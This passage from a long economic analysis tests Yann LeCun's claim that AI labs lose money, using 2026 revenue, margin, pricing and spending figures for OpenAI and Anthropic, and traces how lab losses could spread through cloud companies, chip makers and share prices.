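It is harder to tell whether the gap between price and cost was improving. The audited figures show gross margin rising from 28% in 2024 to 43% in 2025, but the earlier press reports used by Sevilla and colleagues show it falling from 40% to 33%. If OpenAI began to book more of its free use as marketing in 2025, some of the improvement in the audited figures comes only from that change in bookkeeping.

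### Both labs' results in 2026

Anthropic's figures for 2026 come from its share prospectus, filed on 26 October and updated on 2 November. OpenAI has not listed yet, so its figures come from press reports of what it told investors. The table combines Rijo's and Nolan's accounts of the Anthropic filing with two articles by Dina on OpenAI, one from November and the other titled *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (2026). A dash means these sources gave no figure.

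| | January–March | April–June | July–September |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI revenue | About $5.7 billion | $6.7 billion | $10 billion |
| OpenAI adjusted operating result | – | Loss of $10.1 billion | Loss of $10.9 billion |
| OpenAI operating result with stock pay | – | – | Loss of about $13.5 billion |
| Anthropic revenue | $4.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $17 billion |
| Anthropic adjusted operating result | – | Profit of about $2.2 billion | Profit of about $2.5 billion |
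| Anthropic operating result | Loss of $1.7 billion | Profit of $1 billion | Loss of $0.6 billion |

OpenAI's losses are growing more slowly than its sales. Including stock pay, it lost $1.60 for every dollar of revenue in 2025 and about $1.35 in the third quarter of 2026. It still expects to use up $45 billion of cash this year, about 80% more than it had forecast, on revenue of about $35 billion.

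Anthropic blamed its return to a loss in the third quarter mainly on two expenses. It spent $5 billion on computing rented at short notice, which cost much more than computing under its long-term contracts. Judging from SpaceX's accounts, Anthropic paid SpaceX about $5 billion that quarter, so most of the short-notice computing was probably in Musk's data centres. Anthropic also took a $2 billion non-cash charge for a programme that matches employees' donations to charity. Without that charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

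Anthropic almost certainly sells its services for more than they cost to run. Sacra's *Anthropic* put the company's revenue at 2.08 times its total spending on computing and infrastructure in the second quarter and 1.72 times in the third. If all that spending had gone to serving customers, Anthropic's gross margin would have been about 52% in the second quarter and 42% in the third. The true margins must be higher, because some of the spending went to training. Computing costs grew faster than revenue between the two quarters, which gives LeCun some support.

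One accounting choice makes these margins look higher. Cloud companies such as Google resell Claude and keep part of the price. Anthropic counts the full price as revenue and the reseller's share as a marketing cost, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026), while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales.

Suppose a customer pays a reseller $100, the reseller keeps $30 and inference costs $40. Anthropic's method gives a gross margin of 60%. If it counted only the $70 it receives, the margin would be 43%. The operating result would be the same, because $30 is left either way. The accounting choice may partly explain why PitchBook (2026) estimated Anthropic's second-quarter gross margin at only about 44%, though PitchBook made that estimate before the prospectus came out.

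### Whether all the labs were losing money

LeCun's statement that "all of those companies are losing money" was wrong about Anthropic in the quarter he made it. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* had already reported that the company projected an operating profit of $559 million for the quarter. The final figure, released months later, was $974 million.

In LeCun's defence, this was Anthropic's first profitable quarter, and the profit was smaller than the previous quarter's loss, leaving an operating loss of $693 million for the first half of 2026. Both labs then made operating losses in the third quarter, so his statement fits the latest results better than it fitted those of June. Even now, it is true of Anthropic only if one counts the donation charge.

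Headlines about net losses make both companies look much worse. Anthropic had a net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, and OpenAI had one of $38.5 billion in 2025. Both had raised money partly through agreements that gave investors a right to shares later. As the companies became more valuable, so did the shares they owed, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss even though no cash leaves the business.

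Anthropic's cash position shows that these losses are a poor measure of its day-to-day business. It had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculated that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. Anthropic had therefore used up about $10 billion of investors' money since its founding, less than a quarter of what OpenAI expects to use up in 2026 alone.

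### Who gets a subsidy

LeCun said that investors are paying for most people's use of AI. He was probably right about ChatGPT, measured by number of users. It had around 900 million weekly users at the end of 2025, most of whom paid nothing. Free users accounted for 40% to 50% of OpenAI's inference computing, which cost the company about $4 billion a year, or roughly $5 per free user.

But the $4 billion may not have come from investors. OpenAI's paying customers brought in $13.1 billion in 2025, and serving them reportedly cost $4.5 billion. The remaining $8.6 billion was about twice what the free users cost, so one could say that paying customers subsidised the free ones and investors paid for the research. LeCun could answer that OpenAI would have needed $4 billion less from investors without free users. That is true, but $4 billion is only about a fifth of the operating loss.

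Free users have also begun to bring in money. OpenAI started showing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, and by August its advertising business was on course to earn $1 billion a year (Landymore 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*). That would cover about a quarter of what free users cost in 2025, and a smaller share of their current cost if they now use ChatGPT more.

Flat subscriptions can hide another subsidy. Anthropic's individual plans cost $20 a month, or $100 to $200 for heavier use, according to Inter Capital. If serving a subscriber costs $2 per million tokens, someone on the $20 plan who asks a few questions a day might use 2 million tokens a month and cost $4 to serve. A programmer on the same plan who leaves agents running could use 40 million and cost $80, four times the fee.

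The lab loses $60 on the programmer and makes $16 on each light user, so it needs four light users to cover one heavy one. Usage limits help by capping what the heaviest subscribers can cost, and Anthropic had such limits before it rented Colossus 1. Neither lab appears to have published what its heaviest subscribers cost, so it is unclear whether subscriptions as a whole lose money.

LeCun's case is weakest for customers who pay by the token. They bring in most of Anthropic's revenue, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026), and that revenue far exceeds the company's spending on computing. These figures would be very hard to explain if Anthropic were selling most of those tokens below cost. About 250 of its customers had each paid it more than $10 million in the past year, and its investors are unlikely to be subsidizing them.

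Other sellers may be in a worse position. PitchBook argued that the lowest token prices on the market don't cover the cost of serving customers, and that lenders make up the difference. Such a price war would fit LeCun's description well, but the companies he named were OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Whether each model pays for itself

Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI both argue, contrary to critics like LeCun, that each model earns enough to repay what it cost to develop. They say the company loses money over the year only because it is already paying for a bigger successor. Sevilla and colleagues described and tested this argument.

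A lab can lose money year after year even if each model earns more than it cost to train. Suppose a lab spends $1 billion training its first model. The next year, that model earns $2 billion after inference costs, while the lab spends $4 billion training a second. In the third year, the second model earns $8 billion and the lab spends $16 billion on a third. Each of the first two models has earned twice its training cost, yet the lab lost $2 billion in the second year and $8 billion in the third. If the third model also earns twice its training cost and the fourth costs no more to train than the third, the lab will make at least $16 billion in the fourth year.

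For this to happen, each model must earn back its cost before a better one replaces it. GPT-5 seems not to have done so. It was OpenAI's main model from 7 August to 11 December 2025, just over four months. Sevilla and colleagues estimated that OpenAI's products brought in $6 billion over that time and cost $4 billion to run, leaving about $2 billion. OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on research and development in the four months before the launch. At that rate, GPT-5 would have needed ten months to earn back the $5 billion, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three months.

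The $5 billion is a rough measure of what GPT-5 cost. It includes all of OpenAI's research between April and August, some of which must have gone into later models, and leaves out the earlier work that GPT-5 built on. The $2 billion is what OpenAI had before subtracting the costs of staff, marketing and administration. Once Sevilla and colleagues subtracted those, almost nothing remained to pay for research, and OpenAI also owed Microsoft about a fifth of its revenue.

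Leading models had even less time at the top in 2026, when Anthropic overtook its own best model at least twice between June and October. But a lab can spread the cost of one base model over several releases by training it further, as xAI did with Grok 4.6. Customers also often stay with the same lab when it replaces a model. For both reasons, judging a single version by its few months at the top is misleading.

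A fairer test compares a year's research spending with what the lab earns the following year. OpenAI spent $7.8 billion on research and development in 2024 and had $5.6 billion left in 2025 after its cost of revenue, so it recovered about 70% within a year. To recover the $19.2 billion it spent in 2025, it would have to keep 55% of this year's expected revenue of $35 billion. At last year's margin of 43%, it would recover nearly 80%, which is an improvement but still less than the research cost. Some of the models that research produced are already out of date.

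Anthropic has done better than Amodei's argument requires. In the second quarter of 2026, that quarter's sales covered inference, staff and the training of its next models, and the company still made a profit. But its revenue had grown 144% in three months, faster than almost any company can increase its research spending. Growth slowed to 47% in the third quarter, when rented computing took a larger share of revenue.

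The argument also holds only if each larger model brings in much more money than the one before. OpenAI expects its revenue to triple to about $105 billion in 2027. But EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reported that the company's sales were running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, no higher than two months earlier, and that its results for the quarter were nearly 20% below its projections. Two months is too short to show that growth has ended. OpenAI expects to use up another $40 billion of cash in 2027 even if revenue triples. In July it projected that from 2026 to 2030 it would spend $278 billion more than it took in.

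## What raising prices or cutting costs would do

A price rise earns a company more on each sale but usually loses it some sales. Suppose a lab charges $10 for a piece of work that costs $4 to run, which leaves it $6. After a 25% rise it charges $12.50 and keeps $8.50. It can then match its old profit with 71% of its old sales, so the rise pays off unless sales fall by more than about 29%. The formula for other prices is:

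- Break-even fall in sales = price rise ÷ (old profit per sale + price rise)

If the work costs $12 to run and sells for $10, the lab loses $2 on every sale, so losing customers reduces its losses. On 100 sales it loses $200. If it raises the price to $11 and 30 customers leave, it loses $1 on each of the other 70, or $70 in all. The lab has no reason to want those customers back until the price passes $12.

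Anthropic and OpenAI probably make money on most of the usage they bill by the token, but their heaviest flat-fee subscribers can cost far more than they pay. Morales (2026), in *AI costs spike as subscriptions hit pricing wall*, reported that a $200 ChatGPT subscription could cover as much as $14,000 of use at OpenAI's per-token prices. If running costs are a quarter of those prices, such a subscriber costs OpenAI $3,500 a month. The research firm SemiAnalysis used that ratio to estimate subscription margins, though dshr (2026) called it implausible.

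Doubling this subscriber's fee would recover only $200 of the $3,300 loss. A usage limit or a charge for each token would recover far more, so a lab can fix its worst losses without raising its advertised prices.

### Price changes in 2026

The labs have mostly cut prices since LeCun spoke. The table combines the timeline in Woolf's *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (2026) with oaoage's *AI ツールの料金・利用上限の変更履歴（2025年から）*, a Japanese log of official announcements. Where two prices are paired, the first is for a million input tokens and the second is for a million output tokens.

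| Date | Company | Change | Effect for customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 April 2026 | OpenAI | ChatGPT Business, paid yearly, from $25 to $20 a seat | Cut |
| 30 July | OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Luna, its small model, from $1 and $6 to $0.20 and $1.20 | Cut |
| 10 August | Anthropic | Dropped a planned rise for Sonnet 5 from $2 and $10 to $3 and $15 | Rise cancelled |
| 21 August | OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol from $5 and $30 to $4 and $20, for three months | Temporary cut |
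| 22 September | OpenAI | Launched GPT-6 Sol at $2 and $10 | Cut |
| 22 September | Anthropic | Launched Opus 5.5 at $4 and $20, against $5 and $25 for Opus 5 | Cut |
| 29 September | OpenAI | Announced a smaller allowance on its $200 plan | Rise in effect, cancelled on 29 October |
| 30 October | Anthropic | Removed the five-hour usage limit for verified users of its $200 plan | Cut in effect |
| 1 December | Google | Scheduled a rise for Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon from $2 and $10 to $4 and $20 | Rise |
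| 1 January 2027 | Google | Scheduled a rise for two smaller Gemini models from $0.75 and $3.75 to $1.50 and $7.50 | Rise |

Google's two increases are the clearest price rises here, since both double the price of an existing model. OpenAI and Anthropic have instead added more expensive options and kept the cheaper ones. In July OpenAI introduced a Fast mode, which runs GPT-5.6 Sol up to 2.5 times faster for double the price. In September it added a $500-a-month ChatGPT plan, and both companies charged $10 and $50 for their largest models, twice the price of Opus 5. Nobody has to buy these, so they raise income without raising the price of what customers already use.

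Billing by use can sharply raise some people's bills even if the price per token stays the same. Heavy users were shocked when GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting service, switched its coding assistant Copilot to such billing, according to Axios' *Revenge of the AI bubble* (2026). In April, OpenAI began offering businesses seats for its coding agent with no fixed fee and a charge for each token, but in June it stopped taking new orders for them on its Business plan.

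Advertising lets a lab earn money from people who would leave if they had to pay. OpenAI has taken this approach with ChatGPT, but Anthropic is not building an advertising network, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*.

### How companies limited their bills

Until this spring, many companies treated heavy AI use as a good sign in itself. Staff called the habit "tokenmaxxing". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said something was wrong if an engineer on $500,000 a year wasn't using $250,000 of tokens. *The tokenmaxxing comedown*, by the corporate card and bill-payment company Ramp, reported that average monthly token spending among Ramp's customers rose 13-fold between January 2025 and January 2026.

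By early June, customers were complaining to OpenAI about cost. Altman said the issue had never come up before but was "all of a sudden a huge issue", second only to making AI simpler to use at work, according to Axios' *Sam Altman dishes on OpenAI's top token user* (2026). He said it had become a meme for companies to have spent their whole 2026 budget in the first quarter. He promised customers more value for less money, which suggests he was not preparing them for a price rise.

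Uber used up its AI budget by April and then capped employees' use of AI. Its president, Andrew Macdonald, said it was hard to connect rising spending on Claude with more useful features for Uber's customers. Amazon shut down an internal ranking of token use after employees climbed it by giving the AI pointless tasks. The consultancy Bain surveyed 951 large companies and found that AI was saving them far less than they had projected, though most still planned to spend more.

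Other companies told staff to use cheaper models unless they needed a better one. *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*, by Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, reports that the top models' share of the tokens businesses bought fell from a peak of 53% in August to 45% by early September. OpenAI itself suggests using Sol to plan a programming job and Luna to carry it out. At 30 July prices, Luna cost one twenty-fifth as much as Sol, so a customer who moved 80% of a job's tokens from Sol to Luna would cut the bill by 77%.

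It is less clear how many businesses have switched to open-weight models. Steve Hou, head of research at the data company Silicon Data, thinks such switching helps explain the fall in average prices (Phillips, 2026, *The AI boom has a new complication*). Silicon Data's price index, which covers the wider market, fell 54% between late May and late October. But Ramp's index, which covers only OpenAI and Anthropic, fell 48% from its February peak, and customers leaving for other suppliers cannot directly explain that fall.

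Ramp also found that only 6.4% of its customers that buy AI used platforms that serve open-weight models. Those platforms sell closed models too, so the share using open-weight models is probably lower. Ramp's customers are mostly American and lean towards technology companies and startups, so the figure may differ elsewhere.

Open-weight models can still hold down prices for customers who never use them. Many companies can sell access to the same model, so competition pushes its price towards the running cost. The Chinese lab DeepSeek launched its small V4 Flash model in April at $0.14 and $0.28. Stenlund (2026) reported in *Priskrig mellan ChatGPT och Anthropic* that DeepSeek and another Chinese lab, Moonshot, were winning business customers in the US and Europe when OpenAI and Anthropic cut their prices. According to Woolf, OpenAI's own chart showed that without the 80% cut, Luna would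 have been worse value than DeepSeek's larger V4 Pro.

### How much more customers would pay

LeCun's argument makes price rises look difficult. According to 华尔街见闻's *“AI教父”最新警告* (2026), he told CNBC that running these systems at their present level of performance costs far more than users are willing to pay. If that is true of most users, a lab that raised its prices enough to cover its costs would reduce its losses but drive most of its users away. Of the two ways out he named, only cutting costs would then let the labs keep close to their present number of users.

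His remark is too broad for business customers, because their spending on AI varies widely. According to Kharazian's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026), the median business on Ramp spent about $16 per employee on AI in October, while the top 1% spent a median of $10,200. A 25% price rise would cost the median business about $4 more per employee each month, which it would barely notice. It would cost the biggest spenders about $2,550 more per employee each month, or more than $30,000 a year.

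The labs depend on those big spenders, since about 1% of Ramp's businesses account for 80% of spending on OpenAI and Anthropic. SemiAnalysis had argued that heavy customers were unlikely to cut back this year, but SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026) reported that their spending per employee fell 13% in August. Their spending recovered most of that drop in September and rose another 9% in October. August holidays may explain part of the dip, but prices were also falling, so a smaller bill didn't necessarily mean less use.

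Businesses pay extra for models they think are better. In the week ending 23 October, Anthropic received 60.5% of businesses' token spending on Ramp, even though Opus 5.5 cost twice as much as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. The top models from the two labs received 69.5% of spending in October, slightly more than in September.

Sales of Anthropic's Fable 5 suggest that there is a limit to what businesses will pay. In its first month it was the best model on the market, but it accounted for only 6% of the tokens businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of the money they spent there, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*. Kharazian concluded that Fable's price had reached the limit. That goes a little too far, because a month is short and customers could buy GPT-5.6 Sol, which was nearly as good, for half the price. Without such a close substitute, they might have paid for Fable.

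A customer may be willing to pay a lot for AI but very little extra for one lab's version of it. Kharazian told Phillips that a new model can move billions of dollars of business from one provider to another within a month. Woolf noted that programmers can switch models in some coding tools by changing a single setting. If OpenAI alone raised its prices by 25%, it could easily lose more than 29% of its sales. If all the labs raised prices at once, customers would have fewer alternatives, but competition law forbids the labs from agreeing to do so.

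### How labs make an answer cheaper

Caching has produced some of the largest visible savings. An agent works in many short turns, and at each turn the model needs the whole conversation so far, including every file the agent has read. With a cache, the lab stores the results of earlier processing, so the model processes only the new text instead of starting over each turn.

OpenAI charged 90% less for cached input than for new input when it launched GPT-5.6 in June (Willison, 2026). The table shows what a million tokens of an agent's work would cost at Anthropic's list prices if 970,000 were cached input, 20,000 were new input and 10,000 were output. It leaves out any charge for storing the cached text.

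| Model | Cached input | New input | Output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 without caching | – | $9.90 | $0.50 | $10.40 |
| Fable 5 | $0.97 | $0.20 | $0.50 | $1.67 |
| Fable 5.1 | $0.24 | $0.20 | $0.50 | $0.94 |
| Opus 5 | $0.49 | $0.10 | $0.25 | $0.84 |
| Opus 5.5 | $0.19 | $0.08 | $0.20 | $0.47 |

Caching cuts the Fable 5 bill by 84%. In September Anthropic lowered the cached price by another 75% for Fable 5.1, which cuts the total in this example by 44%. Woolf put the saving at 70% to 75%, but that requires cached text to make up nearly all of the bill, and output tokens are so expensive that even a small number adds noticeably to it. Moving from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 saves 43% in the example, close to the saving of about 40% per task that SaaStr reported. These are savings for customers, and neither lab publishes how much caching saves the lab itself.

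Labs also save money by batching, which means processing many users' requests together. To produce each token, a chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory, which takes time, but one fetch can serve the whole batch. Larger batches make each answer cheaper but slower. A chip that answers faster usually serves fewer people at once, which is probably part of the reason OpenAI charges double for Fast mode. OpenAI has not published a separate figure for what batching saves.

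A smaller model needs less computation per token, and so does a sparse model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. A sparse model that uses 100 billion of its trillion parameters per token does roughly a tenth of the arithmetic it would do if it used them all, though the lab still needs enough memory for the full trillion. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) says that Luna matched the best models of a year earlier at about 6% of the cost per task. That figure also reflects other improvements and the price cut, so it doesn't measure how much OpenAI saved by making the model small.

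OpenAI gave better evidence of savings from its software. It used GPT-5.6 Sol to rewrite the low-level programs that run on its chips, which helped cut the cost of serving the model by 20%. Sol also ran hundreds of experiments that made token generation over 15% more efficient. Willison (2026) quoted OpenAI's explanation that chips often sit idle while data moves around, and that Sol found work the system could do in advance, skip or do in parallel.

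Using fewer tokens, as Grok 4.6 did on long office projects, saves money on any hardware. An agent can save tokens by remembering which steps it has finished or by taking a more direct route to the answer. These savings can offset the increase in tokens per task that agents bring, but a lab that bills by the token then sells fewer tokens per task.

Newer chips can produce more tokens an hour, but the saving depends on what the lab pays for them. Prices for renting AI chips rose this year while token prices fell. These two trends alone don't establish that AI costs more to provide than it earns and that the gap is growing, although Phillips (2026) took them as a sign of this in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*. If the rent for a chip rises by 20% but better software and smaller models let it produce 50% more tokens, the rent per token falls by 20%. Higher rents do mean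 that labs need larger gains in efficiency to keep up with falling token prices.

### Who gets the savings

Customers have received much of the benefit of lower costs so far. OpenAI said it was "passing those gains on" when it cut the price of Luna, and Anthropic said the price of Opus 5.5 reflected the model's lower computing needs. Anthropic launched Opus 5.5 on the same day that OpenAI launched the cheaper GPT-6 Sol.

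Some price cuts may have been larger than the savings in running costs. OpenAI reported a 20% fall in the cost of serving Sol. If Luna's running cost fell by the same percentage, an 80% price cut would leave a profit only if Luna had cost less than a quarter of its old price to run. Luna's old margin may have been that high, or its costs may have fallen further. Otherwise, OpenAI is now selling Luna at a loss to keep customers.

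A lab can make up for lower prices if customers buy enough extra tokens. Kharazian reported that in October business spending on AI rose 1.65% while the average price of a million tokens fell by about 21% in a month. If the two figures cover the same purchases, customers bought roughly 29% more tokens. At that rate, the lab that charges $10 and spends $4 would make about 129 sales at $7.90 instead of 100 at $10. Its revenue would rise from $1,000 to about $1,020, but its running costs would rise from $400 to $516, so its profit before other expenses would fall from $600 to just over $500.

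To keep its profit, the lab would have to cut its running cost per sale by 19%. That may be easier than it sounds. The average price fell partly because customers chose smaller models and used more cached text, both of which cost the lab less.

Anthropic's accounts show a similar squeeze. Nolan reported that its adjusted operating margin, which excludes stock pay and the donation charge, fell from 19% in the second quarter to 15% in the third. The company mainly blamed expensive short-term computing. But if it hadn't given up $600 million in price cuts and discounts, and had lost no sales as a result, the margin would have been nearly 18%. It would presumably have lost some sales, so the cuts cost it less than this comparison suggests.

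xAI is adding to the downward pressure on prices. The share of businesses on Ramp that paid xAI rose by 2.2 percentage points in October to 6.3%, and Kharazian expects a three-way race to push prices down further. Google has scheduled a price increase, but it only brings Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon up to the price of Opus 5.5.

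## How losses at AI labs could end in a crash

LeCun expects the bubble to burst if AI labs are still losing money when investors stop funding them. But a company can lose money for years without being part of a bubble, because a loss only means that it spends more than it currently earns. A company is overpriced when its shares cost more than its future profits will justify, which can be true even if it is already profitable. In a bubble, a whole group of assets is overpriced at once because buyers share the same mistaken expectations.

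Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 helps separate the three. Lichtenberg (2026), in *BNP Paribas sees 'panic selling'*, put the company's value at $1.414 trillion at the offer price. Suppose a buyer at that price wants a return of 10% a year, and investors in 2031 will pay 25 times annual profit. Anthropic must then be worth $2.28 trillion in 2031 and earn $91 billion a year. If it keeps 30% of its revenue as profit, it needs annual revenue of about $304 billion, four and a half times its rate in the third quarter of 2026.

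That would take growth of about 35% a year. If Anthropic grows that fast, the buyer will have paid a fair price for a company that was losing money at the time. If revenue only doubles, the company will be worth about $1 trillion and the buyer will have overpaid, even though Anthropic will be earning about $40 billion a year.

LeCun spoke only of present losses. To establish that there is a bubble, he would also have to show that the labs can't earn the profits investors expect, even after changing their prices and costs. In his published remarks, he doesn't estimate what any AI company is worth.

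A "big bubble explosion" also has to involve more than the labs. Much of the money in AI shares is in profitable companies, such as the chip designer Nvidia and the cloud companies that rent out computing power. Losses at OpenAI and Anthropic could bring those shares down only if these companies' profits depend on the labs' spending.

### From a funding round to a share price

Cloud companies and chip makers depend on investors' funding of AI labs through contracts for compute. Investors give a lab money, and the lab signs a long contract with a cloud company. The cloud company borrows against that contract, builds a data centre and fills it with chips. The chip maker's profit rises, and its market value rises by much more, because shareholders expect similar orders for years.

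Suppose investors put $10 billion into a lab, which agrees to pay a cloud company $10 billion a year for computing for five years. The cloud company builds a $35 billion data centre with $10 billion of its own money and a five-year loan of $25 billion at 8%. It spends $25 billion of the total on chips, and the chip maker earns a $12 billion profit on them. If shareholders expect that profit every year and value the chip maker at 20 times its annual profit, its market value rises by $240 billion.

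In the second year the lab fails to raise more money, and its own sales leave only $4 billion for computing.

| | First year | After the failed funding round |
|---|---|---|
| Lab | Pays $10 billion with investors' money | Can pay $4 billion of the $10 billion it owes |
| Cloud company | Receives $10 billion, pays its lenders $6.3 billion | Receives $4 billion, still owes its lenders $6.3 billion |
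| Lenders | Receive $6.3 billion | Lose about $6 billion if the data centre sells for $15 billion |
| Chip maker | Makes a profit of $12 billion | Keeps that profit but gets no new order |
| Chip maker's shareholders | Gain $240 billion on paper | Lose $240 billion on paper |

The lab would probably start by asking for lower payments. The cloud company might agree, since it gains little by suing a customer that has no money, and would look for another tenant for the chips the lab gives up. If it finds one at a similar price, the losses spread no further. Otherwise, the chips stand idle and the company has to write down the data centre, recording in its accounts that the site is worth less than it cost. Lenders then charge more for the next loan or refuse it, which can halt construction projects unrelated to the lab.

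The chip maker's shareholders lose far more than anyone else here, even though the cloud company has paid for every chip, because their gain depended on future orders. So AI shares could fall by many times the sum a lab failed to raise. They could start falling while the lab still had money, as soon as shareholders doubted next year's orders.

A small version of this happened in December 2025, when the Financial Times reported that the cloud company Oracle had lost its main backer for a $10 billion data centre in Michigan. Oracle's shares fell 5.4%, and The Daily Upside's *Bubble fears not spoiling billion dollar AI buildout plans in 26 yet* (2026) noted that Oracle's slump was weighing on Nvidia and other chip makers. The slump did not set off a wider collapse, and US share indexes reached new records in October 2026.

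### Suppliers that invest in their customers

Some companies in this chain are both suppliers and investors. Nvidia sells chips and is also a major investor in companies that develop AI models or build data centres, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Nvidia’s Retreat from Circular Financing Deals*. Google and Amazon own stakes in Anthropic and rent computing power to it, and Microsoft has the same relationship with OpenAI.

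If a chip maker invests $5 billion in a lab and the lab spends it on the chip maker's products, the chip maker reports $5 billion of sales. In effect, it has swapped chips for shares. That may turn out to be a good trade, but the sales are weak evidence of demand because the seller supplied the money. If the lab fails, the chip maker loses both its stake and a customer. Lucent, a telephone equipment maker, took a similar risk in the late 1990s by lending customers the money to buy its products, and it lost heavily when many of those customers went bankrupt.

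Ending these deals would also be risky. After Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over a scandal in November 2026, IEEE ComSoc asked whether his departure could cut off this financing and force labs and cloud companies to build less. Nvidia had reinstated him by early December.

### What the companies have promised to spend

By late October 2026, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, according to a Bloomberg count detailed in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026). About $1.3 trillion is for leases that have yet to begin, some lasting 30 years, and $1.9 trillion is for equipment, energy and other orders. Alphabet's share is more than $1 trillion, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier, and Meta's is more than $800 billion.

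The total includes some spending unrelated to data centres, such as content licences at Alphabet and Amazon. It leaves out existing leases and debts, as IT之家 pointed out. In August, Morgan Stanley arrived at a similar $3 trillion for seven companies, on top of $770 billion of debt and leases already on their balance sheets, according to Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026). The two counts overlap, so they can't be added.

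Actual capital expenditure has also grown very quickly. The four largest cloud and internet companies spent just over $200 billion in 2024, according to Fortune's *Big tech hyperscalers will spend $700 billion on AI infrastructure this year* (2026). They expect to spend up to $740 billion in 2026. The figures below, which add SpaceX, come from Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (2026).

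| Company | Expected capital expenditure, 2026 | Free cash flow, July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | Negative |
| Alphabet | Up to $205 billion | Negative |
| Microsoft | About $170 billion | Positive |
| Meta | Up to $145 billion | Negative |
| SpaceX | Up to $88 billion | Negative |
| Total | Up to $828 billion | |

Alphabet and Meta are among the most profitable companies in the world, but their free cash flow, which is the cash their operations generate minus capital expenditure, is now negative. They can still report profits because the cost of a data centre reduces cash flow immediately but reduces profit only over several years. They have to cover the shortfall with savings, borrowing or new shares.

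Oracle was the first of the large companies to go negative and expects to be positive again in 2028. IT之家 reported that it plans to use supplier financing and advance payments from customers so that it spends less of its own money at the start of a project. Both would shift risk from Oracle to other companies, because suppliers would wait longer to be paid and a lab would have to hand over its investors' cash sooner.

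The labs' spending commitments are large compared with their income. OpenAI and Anthropic account for more than $1 trillion of the roughly $2 trillion in orders that the big cloud companies have yet to fulfil, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla*. Anthropic cannot cancel most of its $518 billion in data centre deals.

If the $1 trillion were spread evenly over ten years, the two labs would owe $100 billion a year. Their combined revenue was running at about $108 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026, and they also have to pay staff and other costs. They can meet these commitments only if revenue keeps growing or investors keep putting in money.

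The consultancy Bain estimated that the construction boom would require $2 trillion of AI revenue a year by 2030, according to *Data-Center Buildout Goes Big*. That is more than 18 times what the two labs earn now. Microsoft, Google and others also sell AI services, so the two labs don't have to earn it all, but the gap gives some idea of how much growth investors are counting on.

### Whether the crash has begun

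Anthropic's listing is the best evidence that investors were still willing to fund labs. On 19 November it raised $81.3 billion, beating the record SpaceX set in June (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The shares closed their first day at just over $97, 17% above the offer price of $83 (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). They fell 9.1% the next day but stayed above $83. Some investors had hoped for more. The company's value was far below the $2 trillion first expected (Tangermann, *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO*, 2026).

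SpaceX's shares rose nearly 50% in their first three days but had fallen below the offer price a month later, according to NPR's *S&P 500 sinks 3.7% and the Nasdaq composite goes negative* (2026). OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June but now plans it for 2027. Altman said in November that demand for AI shares far exceeds supply, though he had an obvious interest in saying so before a share sale.

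AI shares in general fell hard that autumn. The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, set a record on 6 October. By 20 November it had lost more than 10%, which investors call a correction. According to Inquisitr's *S&P 500 and Dow enter correction as AI stocks sell off* (2026), Nvidia's shares fell 13.8% that day, and the Nasdaq-100, which contains many technology companies, was briefly more than 20% below its peak, the usual definition of a bear market.

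Several things caused these falls, and only some of them fit LeCun's argument. On 30 October, investors worried about the cost of data centres, but the chip maker Intel had also published a poor forecast. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* that the next big drop followed the US midterm elections, in which voters backed limits on data centres. Huang's scandal then hit Nvidia, whose shares lost more than a quarter of their value in the weeks to 20 November.

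LeCun thought the labs could not go on paying for the computing they use, whereas shareholders feared after the elections that companies would not be allowed to build enough computing capacity. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that pauses in construction could put about 30% of the new US data centre capacity expected in 2028 at risk, according to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026). Building fewer data centres would reduce orders for chip makers, but would probably raise the rent that owners of existing data centres can charge.

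The companies between the labs and the chip makers showed more of the strain to be expected if LeCun is right. CoreWeave and Nebius borrow heavily to buy AI chips and rent them out. By 5 November, both had lost at least half their market value since the October peak, and the cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default was at a record high.

SpaceX, a stronger borrower, had to offer a yield of 8.3% on a $32 billion debt sale in November, compared with an average of 5.9% on its bonds in June. The difference adds about $770 million a year in interest. Interest rates had risen for everyone since June, so only part of the increase reflects doubts about AI. Luke Lango, an independent analyst whom Lichtenberg quoted, took the deal as a sign that lenders were closing the "capital spigot" to weaker companies such as CoreWeave.

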